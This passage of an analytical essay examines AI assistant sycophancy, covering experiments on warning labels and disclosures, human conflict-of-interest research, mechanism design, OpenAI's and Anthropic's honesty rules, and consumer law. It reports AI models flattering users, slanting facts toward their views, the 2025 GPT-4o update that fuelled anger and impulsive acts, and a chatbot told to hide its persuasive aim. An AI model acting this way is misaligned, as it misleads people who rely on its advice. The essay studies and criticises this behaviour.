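| Trust in its competence | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of replies | No clear change | No clear change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
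| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot and their inclination to return to it, but did not reliably change their conclusions about their own quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence. It looks like a clear case of people knowing an assistant's motive but not applying that knowledge.

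The gap is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Feeling in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 under the explicit warnings, nearly as much as perceived objectivity did. Only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two drops differ. The researchers had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Only two of the six comparisons clearly met that standard, both for willingness to make amends. For feeling in the right, the explicit warnings may have had a small benefit that the experiment couldn't detect.

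Any such benefit would have been modest. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points (an assumed figure), even the most favorable end of the interval, 0.20 standard deviations, is only 0.3 points on the 7-point scale. In the earlier experiment, the gap between the supportive and critical chatbots was 1.03 points on the same scale, though criticism may account for part of it. Nobody in the new experiment talked to an impartial chatbot, so we can't tell from it how much influence a label could have removed.

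The small shift in perceptions may also mean that most participants learned nothing from the banner, because they already knew that chatbots flatter or because they stopped noticing the banner after the first minute. If so, the label experiment mainly failed to inform people, and it is weaker evidence about what they do with the information once they have it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a person might read the warning and still not use it. The labels didn't change users' feeling of being understood, which may be how sycophancy influences people. Users may also accept that chatbots mislead others while doubting that it happens to them. The wording can't have helped, because a warning about agreement "even when you are wrong" will seem irrelevant to someone who is sure she was right, though she needs it most. The warning also gives her no idea how much to discount the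 chatbot's agreement.

### A disclosure that halved persuasion

A more specific warning did much better in an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular policy, use facts, and hide its goal. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

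| Disclosure | Movement toward the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label with intent and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 percent of every group realized they were talking to a chatbot, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People did not know the chatbot's motive, and telling them largely fixed that. Those who were told argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and moved half as far.

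It is hard to tell whether they then discounted enough, because the chatbot argued with facts and a perfect reasoner might also have moved a few points toward its position. But the result shows that people can make some use of a warning about an AI's motives.

Several differences could explain why this disclosure worked when the sycophancy warnings barely did. The card stated what the chatbot would do, whereas the sycophancy label mentioned what it "may" do. The card also named the direction of the slant, which a fixed sycophancy warning can't do because the direction depends on what the user says. People reading the card could resent a campaign for trying to change their minds, whereas a sycophantic assistant leaves their views unchanged. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade, which left more persuasion for the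 disclosure to remove.

### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Human advisers have disclosed their motives for much longer, and the results are not encouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students playing clients estimated the value of coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, while students playing advisers could examine it closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Clients in all three groups earned more for accurate estimates. In one group, advisers also earned more when the client's estimate was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the client guessed too high, and clients in one of these groups saw that conflict disclosed in large type below the advice.

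Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The averages below are in dollars, and the jars' actual value averaged $18.16.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Advice to the client | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Client's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of client's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
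| Client's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate much more, and clients did not allow for enough of it. This is the clearest example of people correcting too little for a known motive. Compared with the group without a conflict, advice was $3.68 higher when the conflict was hidden and clients' estimates were $2.60 higher, so clients removed about 30 percent of the inflation. With disclosure, advice was $7.68 higher and estimates were $3.93 higher, so they removed about half. The increase in the share removed was not statistically significant, and clients were still worse off because the inflation grew by more than their discounting.

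The estimates of clients who read the disclosure were correct on average, almost to the cent, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency in this experiment to underestimate the value of the jars. These clients still had the largest individual errors of the three groups.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects the client to discount the figure may raise it to compensate, which is what a user who thinks ahead fears an assistant will do. Or the adviser may feel less guilty about exaggerating because the client has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations.

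The dissertation also describes a version with 261 people and four houses near campus, which had sold for $175,000 to $200,384. Clients kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who had to handwrite a disclosure $255,394. A later direct replication again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing, but found little or no change in how clients used the advice. In the combined original and replication results, clients earned less when advisers disclosed.

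Other experiments are less pessimistic. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not expect clients to react drastically to a disclosure, and disclosing did not make them find deception more acceptable. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice only slightly have little reason to exaggerate it to compensate. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest altogether. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

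Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which disclosure reduced bias and argue that many of them made dishonesty too easy to spot. In one study, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and clients later received feedback that could reveal advice outside that range as a lie. Real conflicts of interest more often bias people who believe what they are saying, which their clients can't detect. An assistant's flattery is similarly hard to detect, because a user will seldom find a false statement that proves it.

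Disclosure is less likely to make advice worse when the adviser is an AI, at least at first. A human adviser knows the client has been warned and can exaggerate to compensate. In the two AI experiments, the warnings appeared outside the conversation, so the chatbots had no information about them. A chatbot could compensate in this way only if its developer later trained it on the reactions of users who had seen a warning.

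People's difficulty in using a disclosure applies more directly to AI advice. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, for a chance to win $100. Before answering, each student saw a figure that was 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. Some also read whether the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. These warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the figures. The warned students knew the motive but didn't correct for it, perhaps because a number already in mind pulls an estimate toward it, whatever its source.

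People's confidence that they can correct for bias may make this worse. Lab Manager's *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* describes a trial with scientists who review papers for a journal. Most believed strongly that they could correct for an author's conflict of interest if they knew about it, but disclosing conflicts didn't change their recommendations. Leslie John of Harvard Business School pointed out that nobody had told the reviewers how to correct for a conflict. They may also have decided that the papers needed no correction, so the trial is weaker evidence that people fail to apply what they know. A warning that a chatbot "may agree with you" also doesn't tell users how to correct for it.

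### Whether higher stakes lead to deeper reasoning

People may leave what they know unused because thinking takes effort and little depends on the answer. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model in which a player's depth depends on both her ability and the payoffs. She takes step k of reasoning only if

v_k > c_k

where v_k is the value of that step and c_k is its cost in mental effort. As *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* explains, the value is essentially the most she could gain from thinking one step further. Raising the stakes therefore produces more steps, and an experiment by Alaoui and Penta confirmed this.

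Suppose a user has to spend $5 worth of effort to ask why an assistant agreed with her, and another $50 worth to ask whether it has allowed for her discounting (these numbers are invented). If bad advice could cost her $2, she takes it at face value. If it could cost her $20, she discounts it, and above $50 she also becomes an anticipating user. The same person could be at level 0 when choosing a film and at level 1 when choosing a mortgage.

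This is separate in the model from her beliefs about how deeply others reason. Those beliefs can also keep her choices at a lower level, as they did in the guessing game.

If the theory applies to AI advice, experiments with nothing at stake will underestimate how deeply people think about important decisions. Participants in the warning-label experiment lost nothing by giving a flattering account of their behavior. But higher stakes can only help users who see something to gain from another step of reasoning. Someone who is sure that an assistant has no motive has no reason to think about it, however much money is involved. Higher stakes should therefore help more when users know the motive but fail to apply it than when they don't know it.

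*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether stakes affect how much people rely on AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six obscure questions about films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, a meaningful sum relative to the base payment of £0.30.

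| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI | Times they asked the AI (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 28% | 10% | 5.44 |
| Study 2 | Yes | 33% | 17% | 4.93 |
| Study 3 | No | 28% | 11% | 5.27 |
| Study 3 | Yes | 27% | 16% | 4.53 |
| Study 4 | No | 27% | 7% | Advice appeared automatically |
| Study 4 | Yes | 27% | 14% | Advice appeared automatically |

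Payment made people ask for the AI's advice less often and answer more questions correctly. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so the paid participants must have overridden it more often. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, but if paid participants had done so more often, payment should also have helped the people without AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it didn't.

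Even so, paid participants with the AI got only about half to two thirds as many questions right as paid participants without it. They also remained reluctant to admit ignorance. In Study 3, payment raised the share of questions that participants with the AI declined to answer from 2 to 8 percent, while those without it declined 32 percent when unpaid and 41 percent when paid. In Study 2, access to the AI raised unpaid participants' average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

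These participants didn't know that the advice was bad, so they failed at the same point as someone who doesn't know an assistant's motive. But they lacked knowledge of the AI's ability rather than its motives. The AI had no user opinion to flatter, and a person can reject a doubtful answer about a turtle without strategic reasoning. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore show that even small stakes make people more careful with AI advice, but not that stakes make people think harder about why an assistant agrees with them. Nobody appears to have tested that directly. An experimenter could repeat the warning-label study with a decision that costs participants money if they follow the flattery, and see whether the labels then have more effect.

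### What people learn from practice

There is only thin evidence that practice helps where warnings and stakes do not, although someone who has seen an assistant flatter her many times should learn how much to discount its praise. Frequent AI users converged more in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but greater trust in the advice explains this at least as well as practice does. In the coin-jar experiment, everyone learned the true values in the last three rounds, and clients' average earnings fell from $1.64 a round before the feedback to $1.35 after it. The drop could be due to chance, and three rounds is very little practice.

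Some of the Reddit users created their own feedback by asking ChatGPT about things they already understood, such as the quality of their own writing or a plan they knew to be poor. A user who does this can estimate the slant by comparing the answer with what she knows. Her estimate may not hold for subjects she knows less well, where the slant could be larger and she is more likely to need advice.

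## Whether assistants should be designed for shallow reasoners

A company has to decide how its assistant will answer before it knows how deeply a user reasons. If it assumes that users take answers at face value, it will want every answer to be accurate as written. If it assumes that they discount praise as flattery, it might leave some flattery in, expecting them to discount it. Either assumption will be wrong for many people, so the choice depends on which mistake does less harm.

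### Which mistake costs more

In the fasting example, an impartial assistant would rate the evidence at 4 out of 10, and users expect the assistant to slant its rating 2 points toward their own view. A designer who assumes the hopeful user will take the rating at face value has the assistant tell her 4, while one who assumes she will subtract the expected slant has it tell her 6, so that she arrives at 4. The table shows how far each kind of user ends up from the impartial rating.

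| User | Told 4, still expects a slant | Told 4, has learned to expect none | Told 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0 | 0 | 2 too high |
| Discounting | 2 too low | 0 | 0 |
| Anticipating | 4 too low | 0 | 2 too low |

While users' expectations stay as they are, the honest answer is not clearly better than the slanted one. Suppose that users' levels follow the Poisson distribution from the cognitive hierarchy model and that each further level subtracts another 2 points. If users average half a step, the low end of the plausible range, the average error is 1.0 point with the honest answer and 1.4 with the slanted one. At one step the errors are 2.0 and 1.5, and at one and a half steps they are 3.0 and 1.9. The honest answer gives the smaller average error only if more than half of users are credulous, which in this distribution means an average below about 0.7 steps.

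The case for honesty therefore depends on users learning to expect it. Someone who expects no slant subtracts nothing, however many steps of reasoning she takes, because any multiple of zero is zero. An honest assistant can eventually suit users at every level, while a slanted one suits only users who discount its advice and stops suiting them if they come to trust it.

This learning could be slow, since users rarely find out what the impartial answer was. But a discounting user can at least come to trust an honest assistant during a conversation, as Chandra and colleagues' simulated users did. A credulous user never considers whether an assistant is slanted, and in the same simulations was far more likely to become certain of a falsehood.

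The slanted design also requires more information about the user, including which way she leans and how much she will correct. If the assistant misclassifies the hopeful user as a skeptic, it gives her an answer of 2. She still subtracts 2 points for the flattery she expects and concludes 0, which is twice as far from the truth as her conclusion would have been after an honest answer.

### Rules that are safe without strategy

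Economists face a similar choice in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for auctions and markets. Rules that work only if everyone reasons perfectly may fail with real bidders, so some economists look for rules that let people do well without predicting what others will do.

Li (2017) made this idea precise in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the best result she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by sticking to it. Take a bidder who values a lamp at $50. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, no other bid can do better than $50, but bidding $50 is not obviously dominant. If she bids $40, she might win for $1 and gain $49, whereas if she bids $50, she might lose and gain nothing. To see that $50 is still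 the better bid, she has to go through the possible rival bids one at a time.

Now suppose the price rises on a clock and bidders drop out until one is left. A bidder who values the item at $50 gets nothing if she quits at $40, and staying in until $50 can't leave her worse off. Above $50, winning would mean paying more than the item is worth to her. She never has to consider what the others are thinking. In Li's experiments, people chose the best strategy considerably more often under rules of this kind than under equivalent rules that were strategy-proof but not obviously so.

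Other economists keep strategic reasoning in the model but limit its depth. In *Mechanism Design with Bounded Depth of Reasoning and Small Modeling Mistakes*, De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2014) assume that level 0 players tell the truth and that each higher level gives its best response to lower ones. They find that a rule can work for such players only if it is incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is a best response to other people's honesty. This condition is also sufficient if honesty is strictly the best response. A level 1 player expects others to tell the truth, so she does too, and the same reasoning then applies at level 2 and every level above.

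Users can take an honest assistant's advice at face value, however many levels of strategic reasoning they apply. Discounting begins because an assistant gains something by misleading credulous users. If it gains nothing, a discounting user who understands this has nothing to correct, and a user who reasons one level further has no correction to anticipate.

Crawford examined a harder problem in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2021), where a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them. If the designer can't observe the traders' levels and wants a rule under which they report honestly, the best rule is generally a posted price. Each side can only accept or refuse the price, so neither gains by misreporting what the item is worth to them. But a posted price also prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. If the price is $50, a seller who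 values the item at $55 won't sell it to a buyer who would pay $70.

Crawford found that if the designer drops the requirement of honest reports, different rules can do better because they exploit the traders' predictable mistakes. An equivalent assistant would estimate each user's level from her past behavior and tell the credulous user 4, the discounting user 6 and the anticipating user 8. In theory, all three would conclude 4, but they would discover the scheme as soon as they compared answers, and each would then wonder which group the assistant had put her in. An outsider would also find it hard to distinguish such an assistant from a manipulative one.

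### Advice that is sound when taken literally

The equivalent of the clock auction for an assistant is advice that is sound when taken literally. A user who believes exactly what she reads should reach the conclusion that an impartial assistant's evidence would support. True statements alone do not ensure this. Both replies in the fasting example may have been accurate, but each left out the comparison that the user would have liked least. A literally sound reply would have given each user both comparisons.

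Asking a question once as a believer and once as a skeptic can help a user recover the impartial answer. It can also test whether an assistant meets this standard. An assistant that passes could still give bad advice, because it could give both people the same wrong answer. But if its answers differ in a way that isn't justified by treating the users' opinions as evidence, its advice is slanted.

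The comparison with auctions is imperfect because a bidder can see the rules of the clock auction, while a user can't see how an assistant arrived at its answer. She could run the test herself, but designing for shallow reasoners was meant to spare her that kind of work. Somebody else has to run it on many questions and publish the results in a way that gives her reason to believe them.

### What developers did and now promise

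On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

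Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, a copy of a report in The Verge, quotes OpenAI's admission that qualitative assessments had shown signs of a problem before the launch. Its standard evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and its trials with users didn't measure it in enough detail. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior could block future launches.

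The episode supports designing for credulous users, because a safeguard in training failed and users' ratings did not make up for it. If enough people had discounted the flattery and marked it down, the added reward would have pushed the model away from sycophancy. The episode also shows that a written rule is not enough, since OpenAI's guidelines prohibited this behavior at the time, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published guidelines.

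The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If the user gives an opinion, the assistant may sympathize with it but "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". The *Model Spec* also rules out white lies, such as assuring someone who has cheated on his girlfriend that she is sure to forgive him.

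The rule about phrasing is close to the believer-and-skeptic test, and it suits a credulous user because nobody has to correct the answer. In another example, about omission, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku that doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. If the answer only praises the poem, OpenAI marks it as a violation because it doesn't mention the syllables. A reader who took that answer literally would think the poem followed the form.

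OpenAI seems to have intended to design its assistant for shallow reasoners. In February 2025 its employee Joanne Jang told The Verge that users should not have to engineer their prompts to stop the model from just agreeing with them. Asking a question neutrally, or asking it once from each side, is this kind of prompt engineering.

Users can change the default rule against sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity give way only to explicit instructions and shouldn't change with the mood of a conversation. If a user says she is tired of hearing both sides, the assistant may argue from her perspective from then on. She knows about the slant because she asked for it, which is much safer than having to infer it. She could still forget her request by the next week, particularly if the assistant remembers it.

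OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then. An August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions whose wording hides the user's opinion, such as how to deal with a "difficult coworker". On October 29, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar".

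Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant designed with this aim might explain how its answer could be slanted, which would help users reason further instead of only protecting those who don't. The update also covers using conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. An assistant needs that information to be helpful, but it can also infer from it what the user would like to hear.

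Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes its own role in training as crucial. An earlier text known as the "soul document", quoted by wphillipmoore (2026), says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It treats deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty. It also says Claude should avoid sycophancy and not encourage reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. The January 2026 constitution counts white lies and misleading selective framing as dishonest.

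Anthropic's honesty rules also suit a credulous user, and the ban on selective framing covers the fasting replies. The appeal to a person's genuine interest goes further because it also covers someone who recognizes flattery and keeps coming back for it. More strategic reasoning wouldn't help her, since she isn't mistaken about the assistant's motives.

Neither company has fully achieved what it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet completely follow the Model Spec. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found it in 9 percent of them, including 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier checked for signs such as excessive praise and unwillingness to push back. It didn't compare Claude's answers with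 what Claude would have told someone with a different opinion, so the figures may miss cases where Claude chose facts that favored the user's view.

### The reader the law has in mind

Courts and regulators have long had to decide how much suspicion to expect of consumers. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which sounds like a discounting user. The directive also allows ordinary advertising exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally, in effect letting sellers assume that buyers will discount it.

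The average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical one, so a finding that half of users are credulous would not automatically change it. But in a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

The directive has another standard for vulnerable consumers. If a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group, and the trader could foresee this, courts judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. The listed reasons for vulnerability are infirmity, age and credulity. Credulity could include believing AI too readily, but users who do so may not form a clearly identifiable group. Someone who would never believe a car salesman may believe a chatbot completely, so these users are hard to identify in advance. They may also be too numerous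 to count as a special group.

American law once gave credulous consumers more protection than it does now. In a 1937 case about encyclopedia sales, the Supreme Court held that "laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious". In 1983 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, adopted a somewhat stricter test, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their decisions. If a company targets a particular group, such as children, the commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

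The American test may still protect credulous users better than the European one, because under it a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The dispute would then be about whether it is reasonable to take an assistant at its word. A company that advertised its assistant as objective would find it hard to argue that customers were unreasonable to believe it.

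Neither standard fits sycophancy well. Both developed mainly to deal with sellers, and an assistant that takes a user's side against her sister isn't selling her anything. A regulator would probably have an easier case against a company's claims about its assistant than against any single flattering answer.

Legislators have concentrated on making sure people are told that a chatbot is a machine. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbots to carry a notice that they are AI if a reasonable person could otherwise take them for human. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours. New York has required similar notices from AI companions since November 2025. The EU's AI Act, again using the average consumer as its standard, requires disclosure unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect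 person that she is dealing with AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite SB 243 and a New York bill, S9051B, as examples of interest in labels. S9051B would bar AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

A notice that a chatbot is AI doesn't tell users about its slant, and in the warning-label experiment even explicit warnings did not reliably change people's conclusions. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions, and work by Puppart and Aru, in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers. If it is hard to get users to reason at a higher level, there is a stronger case for assistants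 that don't require them to. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend improving how models behave, and worry that labels could give a false sense of protection.

### Paternalism

Some people will find it condescending to design assistants for users who believe whatever they read. Adults deal with salesmen and flatterers all the time, and a company that tries to protect users from being agreed with may end up deciding what is good for them.

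*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer et al., 2003) offers a way to judge such cases. It defends "asymmetric paternalism", meaning policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to those who don't, such as a cooling-off period for door-to-door sales. Advice that is sound when taken literally meets this standard once users have learned to expect it, because a sophisticated user loses nothing when an answer is accurate. It also takes away no options, since the hopeful user can still fast and can still ask for the best case for fasting.

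The objection is stronger against other ways of protecting credulous users, such as refusing to discuss fasting, burying the answer in warnings, or giving the hopeful user an answer of "2" to cool her enthusiasm. That 2 would be slanted in the opposite direction and would mislead her just as much as a 6.

OpenAI's guidelines include an example of where an assistant might stop correcting a user. When the user insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant replies that this contradicts the scientific consensus, adds that it isn't there to persuade him, and doesn't argue further. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, describes a similar aim. She says that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic", and that telling someone a hard truth can be a way of caring for them. Both approaches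 leave the decision to the user, but the company still chooses which truths the assistant volunteers.

### Warmth

People often ask for advice when they are upset, and a correct but cold answer may do them little good. Someone who has just quarreled with her sister may want to feel understood before she hears that she was partly at fault. If removing sycophancy also removed warmth, many users would lose something they value, including those who never believed the flattery.

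Slant concerns the substance of an answer, so an assistant can in principle be sympathetic without it. For example, it can acknowledge that a quarrel was painful and still give an impartial view of it. OpenAI's guidelines explicitly allow an assistant to empathize with a user's opinion without adopting it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants could also present several perspectives or, before giving a verdict, ask questions that help users think the situation through.

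Warmth and accuracy are harder to separate in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who wants both warmth and accuracy therefore has to measure both.

Research on human flattery gives another reason not to leave the correction to users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery affected people's behavior even when they recognized it as insincere. A user can reason correctly about an assistant's motive, dismiss the compliment and still be influenced by it.

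### Users who already discount

Honest advice has a downside for people who have learned to expect flattery. If a company suddenly removed the flattery from its assistant without telling anyone, its most careful users would get worse results for a while. For example, a user who still discounts the assistant's encouragement might give up on a diet that could have helped her.

Companies could shorten this period by publishing how slanted their assistants are on each topic and having outside evaluators check the figures. Anthropic's rates for relationships and spirituality are a start. They give users reason to be more careful with some questions than others, but don't show how much to discount the answers. Announcing only that an assistant is no longer sycophantic would be less useful, because a company whose assistant still flatters users could make the same claim.

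Keeping the slant would be an odd way to help these users. New users arrive all the time, and many of them start out credulous. Users who discount advice also switch between assistants with different slants, so keeping one assistant's flattery at the level they're used to wouldn't make their corrections accurate for the others.

### Whether users want the flattery

A company may also argue that honest assistants will lose customers. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann seem to conflict on this, but both are consistent with people wanting about as much agreement as they get now. If so, a company would gain little by adding flattery but might lose something by removing it.

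OpenAI's experience fits either reading. User ratings helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic, but the company withdrew the update within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the older model for paying customers. Many of the protesters said they missed its warmth. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The protesters were attached to a version without the withdrawn update, so their protest shows demand for GPT-4o's manner but not necessarily for slanted advice.

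If some users do want to hear that they are right, an assistant can still tell them so when they ask. The harder commercial problem is that a thumbs-up records how an answer felt, while the harm from bad advice may appear months later, where the company can't see it. A company that trains on these ratings will tend to overestimate the demand for flattery. It could learn more by asking users some weeks later whether they were glad they followed the advice, though few would reply, and those who never discovered that the advice was slanted would probably say yes.
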